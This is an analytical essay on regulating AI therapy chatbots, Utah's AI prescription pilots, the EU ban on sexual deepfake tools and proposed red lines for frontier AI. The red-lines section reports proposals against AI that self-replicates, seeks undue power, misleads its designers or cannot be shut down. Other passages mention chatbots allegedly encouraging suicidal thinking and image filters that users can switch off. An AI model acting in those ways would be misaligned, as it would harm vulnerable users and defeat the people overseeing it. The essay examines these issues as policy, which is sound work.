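Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits anyone from providing, advertising or offering therapy to the public, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI to schedule appointments, process bills and keep records, including session notes, but they need the client's written consent before recording or transcribing a session for this purpose. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions independently, hold therapeutic conversations with clients, or detect emotions or mental states. The rule on detecting emotions is stricter than the EU's ban on emotion recognition, which exempts medical uses. The Act also forbids AI to produce treatment plans without the therapist's review and approval, which implies that AI may produce plans if the therapist reviews and approves them.

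Nevada's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) forbids companies to offer a system "specifically programmed" to do what would count as professional mental health care if a person did it. They also may not suggest that a chatbot can provide such care, or knowingly program it to call itself a therapist or a doctor. Therapists may use AI only for administrative tasks, a tighter limit than in Illinois, and must check the notes and reports it produces. Public schools may not use it to do the mental health work of counsellors, psychologists or social workers.

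A company can't get round either ban by proving that its chatbot is safe, and neither law has an exception for clinical trials.

Neither law mentions general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Nevada's word "specifically" seems to exclude them, since their makers train them for many uses. Illinois defines therapy more broadly, as services to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental health, which could describe a chatbot that comforts a man after his divorce. But the makers of general chatbots would presumably rely on the Act's exemption for self-help material that doesn't purport to offer therapy, and a court might have to decide whether a conversation counts as "material".

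| | Illinois | Nevada | Utah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offering a chatbot as a therapist | Ban | Ban | Legal on conditions |
| Therapists' own use of AI | Administration, records and some reviewed work | Administration and records | Outside the chatbot law's main rules |
| Maximum fine per violation | $10,000 | $15,000 | $2,500 |
| Enforcer | Department that licenses professionals | State health division | Consumer protection division |

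None of the three laws gives users a right to sue for a breach, as Boston's ordinance on face surveillance does.

### Utah's conditions

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) covers generative chatbots that hold the kind of conversation someone would have with a therapist, if the supplier says they can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition, or if a reasonable person would believe they can. A company therefore can't avoid the law just by leaving the word "therapy" out of its advertisements.

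The chatbot must tell users that it is AI before they start, again if they return after more than a week, and whenever they ask. The supplier may not sell what users type or use it to choose which products to advertise to them. It may share health information only in limited cases, such as with a user's doctor if the user consents.

A supplier can also earn some protection against a charge of practising without a licence if it files a written safety policy with the state, follows that policy, and documents how it built the chatbot. The policy must describe, among other things, how licensed therapists take part in development and how the supplier responds to an acute risk of physical harm. To qualify, the supplier must also test, before release and regularly afterwards, that the chatbot poses no greater risk than therapy with a human.

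That is a demanding standard, but the law doesn't require the state to check the tests when a company files its policy. The company has to prove its compliance only if it needs the defence. Many may never need it, so the safeguard could be weak in practice.

### An acne pilot in three stages

Utah supervises some products much more closely. According to the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office can agree to temporarily adjust how an existing rule applies to a particular AI product. It made its first such agreement in December 2024 with ElizaChat, a company with a mental health app for young people. TechBuzz (2024) reported that the company still had to obey consumer protection law.

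In early 2026, Utah began a pilot that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, including some for depression, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. The state's Medical Board objected that the AI would authorise refills independently. In its reply, the Utah Division of Professional Licensing (2026) defended the pilot's safeguards but promised to involve the board more in future.

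In October 2026 Utah went further and let the company Nolla Health use AI to issue first prescriptions, for acne. The service starts at $4.99 a month, as Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. Doctors' supervision loosens in three stages:

1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it.
2. Up to the 500th patient, the system issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterwards, every day.
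3. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week.

The system treats only adults, uses only creams and other topical products, and does not treat severe acne. It chooses from pre-approved treatments using photos of the face and answers about the patient's health. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that, according to the company, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. Doctors also disagree with one another, so the remaining recommendations weren't all mistakes.

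Under the Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), Nolla may not sell patients' data, imply that the state endorses it, or use its terms of service to limit its liability for harm. Nolla's permission expires after twelve months unless the agreement is extended, so the state doesn't have to make a case against the pilot to end it.

Supervised use lets Utah learn how well an AI system works. If Nolla's system often chooses the wrong cream, doctors will probably find out in the first stage, before any patient uses it. If it works well, Utah will have a reason to allow more. Under Illinois's ban, a company with a promising therapy chatbot can't collect such evidence from the state's residents, and its only remedy is to persuade legislators to change the law.

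But the stages are much better at catching common errors than rare ones. An error that affects one patient in 50 has an 87% chance of appearing at least once in the first 100 patients. For an error that affects one in 1,000, the chance is about 10% in the first 100 and 39% in the first 500, so doctors would probably move to weekly samples without having seen it. That seems acceptable for acne, where most errors would cause little lasting damage. For a therapy chatbot, the most important error might be a bad answer to one suicidal person in several thousand users, so copying Utah's numbers would be reckless.

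ASCO AI in Oncology and Bruce also describe the stages by numbers of patients. A stricter design would return the pilot to an earlier stage if its error rate reached a set limit, since treating 500 people doesn't by itself show that they were treated well.

Utah's office has since defined proper supervision in a draft law from November, described in Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026). The draft defines "meaningful review" as a clinician evaluating each output for the individual patient before the patient receives it, with the power to change or reject it. Checking a sample doesn't count, and neither does approval by a clinician with too little time to judge. By this definition, the acne pilot has meaningful review only in its first stage. The draft would allow systems without such review only under a temporary agreement with the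 state, and the agreement could not waive liability for malpractice.

Even a conscientious doctor reviewing the software's output may have reason to defer to it, because overruling it carries a legal risk that agreeing with it may avoid. In a study of 652 adults that Nonalgorithmic reports, 56% sided with the patient when a radiologist working without AI missed a brain bleed, compared with 73% when AI had flagged the bleed and the radiologist still missed it.

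Liability for the AI's mistakes is also unclear. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, said in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts had not settled whether an AI company bears the responsibility that a prescribing doctor normally would. The draft would treat whoever controls an autonomous system as a health care provider, whom patients could sue for malpractice. Utah can waive only its own rules, not federal law. Sara Gerke, a law professor quoted by ASCO AI in Oncology, asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needed federal permission before the pilot began.

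### Monitoring in the European Union

The EU has neither banned therapy chatbots nor set up pilots for them. In its 2026 review of the AI Act, the European Commission considered a member state's question about whether self-help chatbots should be classed as high-risk. It replied that a chatbot marketed for a specific mental health condition would probably be a medical device and have to meet the strict requirements for such devices. It thought the existing prohibitions might cover the worst cases, as it did for addictive design.

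This leaves out many chatbots whose makers call them wellbeing tools. These chatbots must tell users that they are AI, and data protection law applies, but most don't fit any high-risk category. The Commission wants to collect more evidence before considering a change. A company can therefore get lighter rules by making weaker claims about the same product, and it then has little reason to run the clinical studies that a medical device would need. Utah's test of what a reasonable person would believe deals with this problem better.

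### Evidence of harm and benefit

In June 2026, *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reported that characters on five companion and role-playing sites had claimed to be licensed doctors and supplied false Pennsylvania licence numbers. The reporter sometimes had to create the doctor character first. Users are less likely to be deceived by a doctor they have just invented than by one they find ready-made, but a false licence number doesn't benefit patients in either case.

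The most serious allegations concern suicide. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his death, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family. The lawsuit does not itself prove that ChatGPT caused his death. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Most of them were presumably in distress before they opened the chatbot, so the figure indicates how many vulnerable people its answers could affect rather than how many it harmed.

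*Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore et al., 2025) compared language models' responses with those of human therapists. The therapists responded appropriately 93% of the time, and the models less than 80%. Some chatbots missed obvious signs that a user might be suicidal and answered only the user's factual question. The models tested are now old, so the gap may have narrowed, but even a much lower failure rate would still mean many inappropriate responses across millions of conversations.

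By contrast, Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth College, in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They gave 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders four weeks with the chatbot and put 104 others on a waiting list. Symptoms fell by an average of 51% in users with depression and 31% in those with anxiety, significantly more than in those on the waiting list.

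The trial doesn't show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, because nobody in the comparison group saw one as part of the study. People who know they are waiting for treatment may also improve less than they otherwise would. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when a participant seemed to be at risk or the chatbot gave a bad answer, so the result is good evidence for supervised use of a chatbot but weaker evidence for unsupervised use.

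The two sides were largely talking about different products. The deaths and false claims of being licensed involve general-purpose and companion chatbots, while the benefits come from a purpose-built system supervised by clinicians. The Illinois and Nevada laws apply most clearly to that kind of system.

### Why the states chose differently

The severity of the harm doesn't explain the pattern well. Bad advice to a suicidal person is far more dangerous than the wrong skin cream, yet Utah requires a doctor to approve the first 100 acne prescriptions and lets companies release therapy chatbots without prior approval.

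Professional licensing is a better explanation. A pharmacist needs a valid prescription, so Nolla had to ask the state for relief before it could start, and the state could attach conditions. A company that offers conversation can start without asking the state, and regulators then have to decide whether it is practising therapy.

Licensed professionals also had an interest in the bans. The Nevada chapter of the National Association of Social Workers says in *AI regulation in Nevada* that it "led the charge" for the state's law. Supporters of the Illinois Act said it would protect patients from unqualified AI and protect the jobs of the state's thousands of behavioural health providers, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *Illinois Enacts Act Prohibiting AI Therapy* (2025). Therapists know the risks better than most people, so their support is some evidence for the bans. But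 protecting their jobs is not a reason to deny treatment to a patient who can't find a therapist.

Utah officials looked at the same workforce and drew the opposite conclusion. Zach Boyd, who runs the state's AI office, told Managed Healthcare Executive (2026) that prescription renewal was interesting partly as a way to use health workers efficiently. His office existed before the bans and could negotiate with one company at a time, which made cautious approval easier. But the office had only four staff, according to a comparison of state laws by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, and it would need many more to supervise dozens of pilots closely.

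Party politics explains little about why some states chose bans and others chose conditions. Nevada's Assembly passed its bill 42 to 0, according to the legislative tracker Plural, and a Republican governor signed it. Illinois has a Democratic governor, while Republicans control both Utah, which chose conditions, and Tennessee, which chose a ban. There are too few states to separate the influence of the professions from that of an office like Utah's.

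### What people use instead

Many people who want help from AI don't look for a therapy product. McBain and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Generative AI for Mental Health Advice Among US Adolescents and Young Adults*, surveyed 1,058 Americans aged 12 to 21. About 13% had used generative AI for advice when they felt sad, angry or nervous, as had 22% of those aged 18 to 21. Someone in Chicago can still ask a general chatbot for this kind of advice, and a ban on therapy apps gives them another reason to do so.

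Nevada's legislators seem to have expected people to keep turning to AI despite the ban, since their law requires the state to publish advice for those who use it while seeking relief from a mental health condition.

The bans have affected some specialised apps. The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that Ash, an app designed for therapy, was turning away users in Illinois with a message that the law had banned apps like it and left unregulated chatbots free to cause harm. The company Earkick had changed its chatbot's description from "empathetic AI counselor" to "chatbot for self care". Such relabelling may reduce users' trust in a chatbot without making its answers safer.

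No penalty under either ban appears to have become public by early December 2026. The best-known case comes from Pennsylvania, which Ruder doesn't list among the states with bans. The state sued the role-playing site Character.AI in May 2026, and a false medical licence number was a key part of its argument. Investigators found the evidence by talking to the chatbot, as any member of the public could, but they would find it much harder to learn how often a general chatbot gives therapy in private conversations.

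A ban on AI posing as a licensed professional therefore does well on most of the six tests. Falsely claiming a licence has almost no legitimate value, legislators can define it narrowly, and an inspector can check for it in minutes. *As AI 'Therapists' Dish Out Advice* (Ibarra, 2026) describes a California bill that would go further and forbid AI to practise psychotherapy. That broader ban is harder to justify, because AI therapy may have real value and people can easily turn to a substitute that nobody has tested as therapy.

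The Reason Foundation's *Nevada’s ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* objects that Nevada could be denying its residents a safe and effective treatment. The foundation campaigns for lighter regulation, and the evidence doesn't yet show that an unsupervised chatbot is either safe or effective. But the objection is strongest for people who can't see a human therapist. They lose access to a product that clinicians might have designed and tested, while still having a general chatbot on their phone.

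A bill in the Illinois General Assembly would exempt clinical research at academic medical centres from the state's ban. Researchers would need approval from an ethics board, safety tests before anyone used the system, and monitoring that could detect a crisis in real time. Licensed professionals would remain responsible for the care, and AI could only supplement it. The state would have to report on the results by July 2029, and the exemption would end in January 2030 unless legislators renewed it. A moratorium with an exemption like this one seems better than a permanent ban on unsupervised therapy chatbots, because it would keep an unproven product off the market while researchers tested whether it works.

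## The EU ban on sexual deepfake tools

Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and systems that generate child sexual abuse material. No safeguard makes it lawful to use AI to make either kind of material. But a company offering a general image generator can comply by adding adequate safeguards, so for that company the ban works much like a set of conditions.

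### What prompted it

EU law previously dealt with sexual deepfakes mostly after someone had made them. According to Euronews, regulators relied on a mix of rules on data protection, image rights and platform liability, none of which specifically prohibited making the images. Meanwhile, the images had become very easy to make. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) describes a service that provides the first few pictures for free and asks only for an email address. An ordinary portrait from the internet is enough to create one.

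The Digital Omnibus that the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 did not include a ban on these tools. In late December, Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, gained the ability to edit pictures, and users began asking it to undress women and girls in photos that other people had posted. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes an "avalanche" of sexualised deepfakes created and shared directly on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

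The group extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, so the figure for children is based on only about a hundred pictures. The group also counted images of people in swimwear or underwear, and could not tell who had consented. The estimate is good evidence that a general-purpose product can sexualise people on a very large scale, but it doesn't show how many of the images the new law would forbid.

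Child protection groups were already campaigning against undressing apps. Child Helpline International's *EU Agrees to Ban AI Nudifying Tools and AI-Generated CSAM* describes how the Omnibus gave them a chance to add a prohibition to Article 5. Parliament approved the whole package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Because the package also postponed the high-risk rules, the abstentions don't show how many members doubted the ban. The Grok scandal is the most likely reason why governments that had wanted no new prohibitions in 2025 accepted this one a year later.

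### What counts as a prohibited image

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two points to Article 5. Point (ba) covers realistic images, videos and audio that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or the person engaged in sexually explicit activity. The material is lawful only if the person has explicitly consented to that particular use of AI, so having posed for a nude photograph is not enough.

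Only the person has to look realistic, not the setting. A lifelike nude of a politician on the moon would meet this requirement, but a cartoon would not. The body doesn't have to match the person's real one, which matters because the software has to invent what the clothes covered.

Intimate parts include the genitals, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. The ban does not cover partial nudity that reveals none of these, such as a generated picture of a colleague in an ordinary bikini. It therefore excludes much of what Grok produced in January, even though many of the women in those pictures felt humiliated. The drafters may have been trying to protect products such as virtual fitting rooms, which recital 12 gives as an example of a lawful use.

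Under paragraph 1b, editing an existing intimate picture to remove more of the person's clothes is a prohibited manipulation, but brightening the picture or changing its background is not.

Point (bb) covers child sexual abuse material. It applies regardless of consent, and the child does not have to be identifiable or real. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an article by the international hotline network INHOPE, notes that generative tools can produce such material without starting from a photograph of a child.

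### Who breaks the ban

A provider breaks the ban by putting a system on the market in either of two situations:

1. The system's purpose is to produce the prohibited material.
2. The prohibited material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, which users can get without significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse.

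A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Accidental output doesn't count, and neither does using a badly protected system for lawful work. This produces the following results for three kinds of system:

| System | Company that offers it | Business that uses it to make a fake nude | Business that uses it for lawful pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undressing app | Breaks the ban | Breaks the ban | No breach |
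| General image model with working filters | No breach | Breaks the ban if it gets round the filters | No breach |
| General image model without adequate filters | Breaks the ban | Breaks the ban | No breach |

An undressing app could in theory be lawful if everyone it depicted had consented, but its provider would need a reliable way to collect and demonstrate that consent. A tick box is useless for this because the user is usually not the person in the photograph. Mantzarlis (2026), in *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today*, found that tick boxes and pop-up warnings seemed to be the main precaution on the biggest undressing sites. When Mantzarlis and a colleague uploaded a lifelike AI-generated portrait to ten of these sites, none rejected it because of its content. Without requiring payment, eight began undressing it and six displayed a nude result.

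For a general image model, recital 12 lists possible safeguards, including removing certain images from the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering requests and results, and detecting abusive users. If someone still gets around the safeguards, the provider must make reasonable corrections, but one such case doesn't prove that the provider broke the law. Grok, as it worked in early January, would probably have belonged in the bottom row of the table in cases where it produced actual nudity.

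The table refers to businesses because the AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use a system for purely personal, non-professional purposes. It is therefore doubtful that the ban reaches a teenager who undresses a classmate's photo at home, although Alexandersson (2026), in *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*, reads it as applying to private individuals as well. If the ban does not apply, prosecutors would have to use criminal law, which the regulation leaves unchanged. A 2024 EU directive gives member states until June 2027 to criminalise the public sharing of such images.

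### A duty to mitigate inside a ban

Only part of this prohibition is a strict ban. It forbids anyone it covers to use AI to make sexual deepfakes, and it forbids companies to sell tools made for that purpose. Companies that provide general-purpose systems have a duty to mitigate this use, which they meet by installing effective safeguards.

The ban carries the highest maximum fine in the Act, which sets it apart from most other mitigation duties. According to Jarovsky, a large company that fails to mark its output as AI-generated risks less than half as much. The grace period for that marking duty ended on the same day. Nobody has to approve a company's safeguards in advance, so the company releases its product and bears the risk that a regulator will later find them inadequate.

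The prohibition is also not a full ban on the capability. Recital 12 allows providers to develop the technical ability to generate such images, and restricts only what they put on the market or into service. A model that can draw a realistic naked body is useful to artists and medical illustrators, but the same ability lets it produce a fake nude of a neighbour. Banning the ability would therefore also prevent the legitimate uses.

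A duty is easier to enforce when it falls on providers rather than users. The warrant rules for facial recognition work only if thousands of police officers follow them. When an image generator runs on its maker's servers, a filter there applies to every request. Compliance then depends mostly on one company, which a regulator can identify and fine. This advantage disappears when users run their own copies of the model.

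By amending Article 5, legislators got a rule that applied within seven months of the political deal. The requirements for high-risk systems don't apply yet, and a general image generator doesn't fit any of the areas on the high-risk list. Because of the amendment, "prohibited practice" no longer reliably means something a company may not do under any conditions. It may never have meant that, since the ban on manipulation was already partly conditional.

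### How good the safeguards must be

"Reasonable and adequate" has no fixed meaning, so a company can't look up how many fake nudes its model may let through. To use invented figures, if users made a million attempts a month and a filter stopped 99.9% of them, a thousand images would still get through. The company and the people shown in those images could disagree about whether the filter was adequate.

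Under Recital 12, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited output in the specific case. The first condition lets a regulator compare a company's filters with the best ones its competitors use. The second means the company needs test results. But "sufficiently" is as vague as "adequate". The recital also seems more lenient than paragraph 1a, which requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the output, and a court would have to give the paragraph priority.

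A fixed failure rate would be clearer, but it would soon be out of date, and companies could choose easy tests to meet it. The looser wording seems better for a technology that changes every few months, provided companies get guidance. So far they have only draft guidelines. The public can comment on them until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban took effect, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

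The vagueness mainly affects companies that have installed a filter, since a company without one fails to comply on any reading of the law. The law penalises weak filters but not excessive ones, so a cautious company may refuse every request for nudity, including an artist's imaginary figure or an illustration of how to check for breast cancer.

Recital 14 defends the ban as a justified and "closely tailored" limit on freedom of expression. The ban applies only to realistic depictions of identifiable people who haven't consented, and providers of general-purpose AI need only take reasonable measures. These limits are a good answer to the objection that the law forbids too much, but they don't address the lawful pictures that companies will refuse to make for fear of a fine.

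### Open weights and authorised testing

Article 5 also applies to open-source systems, so someone who retrains an open-weight image model to undress people and offers the result as a system is the provider of a banned system. Alexandersson points out that it is less clear whether the ban covers someone who only publishes a model's weights. The ban applies to AI systems, and weights are only one component that someone still has to build into a system.

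Even if it covers them, the safeguards test is hard to apply. Some open-weight image models come with a separate filter that a user can switch off by editing a line of code. If a court decided that this was not a "significant technical modification", the publisher would need protection that is harder to remove, for instance by leaving nudity out of the training data. Retraining the model on thousands of nude pictures would probably be a significant modification, and the person who did it would be responsible.

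Under recital 12, a provider's corrections must be reasonable given how it released the system, and the recital uses open-source releases as an example. A publisher that can't recall downloaded copies therefore presumably owes less than a company that can quickly update its website. That is fair to the publisher, but it means the duty is lightest where releases are hardest to fix. The problem already exists, since at least two of the sites in Mantzarlis's test labelled their model as Qwen, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The operators of those sites remain liable whatever a court decides about Alibaba.

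The safeguards test also creates a legal risk for testers. The only convincing way to show that a filter works is to try to defeat it, and with child sexual abuse material, a successful attempt could itself be a crime. Point (bb) therefore makes an exception where national law provides a defence. Recital 13 mentions police investigations and "red-teaming", in which testers try to get past a system's safeguards. A developer in a country without a suitable defence may have to prove that its filters work without properly trying to defeat them.

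Point (ba) has no equivalent exception for images of adults, but developers can test with photographs of consenting volunteers. Testing is harder for outsiders. Mantzarlis used an AI-generated face to avoid harming anyone, so the results show that the sites don't filter out nudity, but the images fall outside the ban because they don't depict an identifiable person. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process images, or legally protecting testers who use real photographs donated for the purpose. Legal protection would cost little and would let journalists and researchers do some of the regulators' work.

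### Is the ban justified, and can it work?

The case in principle for banning undressing apps is about as strong as the case for a ban can be. Without the consent of the person pictured, the apps have almost no legitimate value. Better software increases the harm by making the fakes more convincing. The harm can be severe and lasting, and once a picture has spread, the victim can never be sure that every copy is gone. Real consent is the only safeguard that would solve the problem, and the biggest sites don't appear to verify it.

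The same tests give a different result for general image models. These models have a great deal of legitimate value, and filters can prevent much of the harm, so requiring filters is better than a flat ban. The regulation makes roughly this distinction.

The tests of workability are harder for the ban to pass. Legislators defined the prohibited image precisely, but not the safeguards. Undressing sites are easy to find because they need customers, yet nine of the ten most-visited were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban took effect, according to Mantzarlis. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reports that the only one that appeared to be down was under Estonian law. Lena Schilling, an Austrian member of the European Parliament who has herself been a target of deepfakes, compared an unenforced ban to "a speed limit without speed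 cameras".

One day is too short to judge the law. A fairer test would be to count visits from the EU again after a year of enforcement and compare the total with the 6.3 million counted in October 2026. This would show roughly how much of the use remains, although it would miss people who had moved to smaller sites or were running an open-weight model at home.

Enforcement will probably be weakest against the offenders who are hardest to reach. The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI built into the largest online platforms, so it is responsible for Grok on X. An undressing site that runs on somebody else's model generally falls to a national authority. Before the ban took effect, a Luxembourg regulator told Tech Policy Press (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*) that it could not enforce the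 AI Act until the country passed its own law.

Pressure on the companies that undressing apps depend on may achieve more than fines, because an anonymous operator abroad can ignore a fine but still needs hosting, payments and visitors. On the first day of the ban, the European Commission used the EU's law on online platforms to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to keep these apps off their services.

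*Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) calls for legal duties for hosts, payment providers and domain registrars as well as app stores. The researchers searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament, and report that one in six of the women were "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography. That figure includes women whose names only appeared on pages linking to undressing tools. The researchers found manipulated images of eight members, all women, still online.

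American and British law focus more on the images than on the tools. Both countries now require platforms to remove sexual deepfakes within 48 hours, whereas the EU sets no fixed deadline, as Shultz and colleagues point out. A removal rule helps only after someone has published the image, and the victim usually has to find it first. But the rule works regardless of which software made the image, including an open-weight model on a private laptop. A British law of 2025 also makes it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, which covers the private users whom the AI Act probably misses. These measures are compatible with the EU's ban, and European victims would benefit from a removal deadline too as long as most of the big undressing sites stay online.

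## Which uses of frontier AI would meet the tests for a ban

The EU banned undressing apps after people had used AI to make millions of sexualised images. Scientists and campaigners who want "red lines" for frontier AI are asking governments to act earlier, because some of the harms they fear would be irreversible. Their proposals range from keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions to halting work on superintelligence, AI that would far outperform people at almost every mental task. The case for a ban is much stronger for some of these proposals than for others.

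### The proposals

In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), they agreed that no AI system should:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
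- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might do any of these things.

The ban on misleading designers helps enforce the other four, because a safety test is useless if the system can fool the testers. The scientists also put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems won't cross the lines.

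The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* began at the UN General Assembly in September 2025 with more than 200 prominent signatories, according to SpaceDaily. It now has over 300. The signatories want governments to agree on enforceable international red lines by the end of 2026. The campaign endorses no particular line, but its organisers offer examples. Six concern uses of AI: nuclear command, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, impersonating humans, harm to children, and superhuman persuasion of large populations. Four concern the systems themselves: agents that can attack critical infrastructure, systems that help with weapons of mass destruction, systems that replicate or improve themselves without authorisation, and systems that people can't shut down.

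The organisers have since held six workshops and report that the same six areas of risk came up at each: help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; mass manipulation; and children's safety. They see this as possible convergence, but the evidence is fairly weak, since people who attend a workshop on red lines probably worry about similar things already. Mass surveillance, which many governments practise, is among the organisers' examples but not among the six areas.

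Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight colleagues proposed conditions for a good red line in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025). The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, a violation should be severely harmful and obviously unacceptable, and the line should apply everywhere. Compliance should also be difficult enough that a simple filter on a model's output won't achieve it. They aim to make developers build systems that can be shown to be safe, as aircraft makers must.

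These conditions leave out the benefits of what a red line forbids and whether milder safeguards would work. A red line could therefore meet all of them and still be bad policy. Russell and colleagues acknowledge that some of the group's own examples don't meet the conditions. For instance, countries define discrimination differently, so a line against it would not be universal.

The most far-reaching proposal is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025. Its signatories want to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and the public strongly supports building it. The prohibition would be both a moratorium and a capability ban. Early signatories included the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, according to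 Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). More than 71,000 people have now signed.

### The case against red lines

A ban on an ability usually removes good uses along with bad ones. A model capable enough in virology to help a terrorist can also help someone design a vaccine. If a ban prevents the discovery of a drug, the patients it would have cured will never know, so they can't object. Russell and colleagues accept part of this objection, and list overly punitive rules that limit innovation among the problems of enforcement.

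The AI industry disagrees about how much would be lost if development slowed down. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to go ahead at full speed. Both groups have a stake in the outcome. Nvidia sells the chips that faster development needs, and a company already ahead may gain from a slowdown that its rivals have to observe.

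Critics also object that the terms are vague. The Beijing scientists would forbid AI from increasing its power "unduly", and the Global Call's organisers would forbid weapons without "meaningful" human control. In Kaplow's terms these are standards, but no international court has the job of deciding what they mean. The organisers reply that exact definitions must come from talks between scientists and diplomats. That is reasonable for a campaign, but the signatories have agreed that some things should be forbidden without agreeing which, so a government could support a vague red line without changing anything it does.

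Governments' main objection seems to be that a ban gives an advantage to states that ignore it. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued in November 2026 that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Anton Leicht makes a related argument that international agreements can't bind an American government that treats control over its own AI development as a strategic imperative (as summarised in Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, 2026).

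The strength of this objection depends on what the ban forbids. A state gains a lot by secretly building better drones than its neighbours, but very little by letting software decide when to start a nuclear war. For superintelligence, the objection holds only if whoever builds it first can control it. If they can't, they are in as much danger as everyone else, and a state has no reason to join the race even if its rivals cheat. Much of the disagreement over banning superintelligence is therefore about how controllable it would be.

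### Nuclear launch

Suppose a state lets an AI system launch its missiles when the system classifies an event as an enemy attack. The best argument for this is that it would deter an enemy who hopes to kill the state's leaders before they can respond. But automation adds little deterrence if the state has missile submarines, because their human crews can already retaliate after a surprise attack.

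If an AI system had authority to launch nuclear weapons, the harm from a mistake could hardly be worse or more permanent. Nobody could show that the safeguards work, because there are no records of real nuclear attacks to test the system on and its developers would have to rely on simulations. In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought a real attack would involve far more and reported the warning as a false alarm. A machine with authority to act on the same readings might have started a war. Even a one-in-1,000 chance of a mistaken launch each year would add up to about 5% over 50 years.

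A system that works as designed can also be dangerous, because its speed leaves less time to negotiate or to discover that a warning is false. Machine authority to launch nuclear weapons therefore meets all four tests of principle for a ban. A state can adopt this ban alone without becoming much weaker, so the objection about rivals has little force here.

AI that only advises is a harder case. If a president has ten minutes to respond and the screen shows a 97% probability of attack, the president formally makes the decision, but the software's estimate has probably largely determined it. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council in November 2026 that any integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications would be "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). His position goes further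 than a ban on machine launch authority, and it might go too far, since software that compares satellite and radar data could have helped Petrov recognise the false alarm sooner. Strict testing seems better than a ban for tools of that kind.

### Weapons that select and attack people

Armed forces have stronger reasons to want autonomous weapons. A drone that chooses its own targets can keep fighting when the enemy jams its radio link, and it can react faster than a human operator. Supporters add that software doesn't panic or take revenge, so it might kill fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do, in which case a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

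The argument that autonomous weapons do harm even when they work depends on who could use them. A ruler who wants to massacre a minority now needs thousands of soldiers to take part, and some of them may refuse. With enough autonomous drones, a few people could do it, and accurate drones would make it easier.

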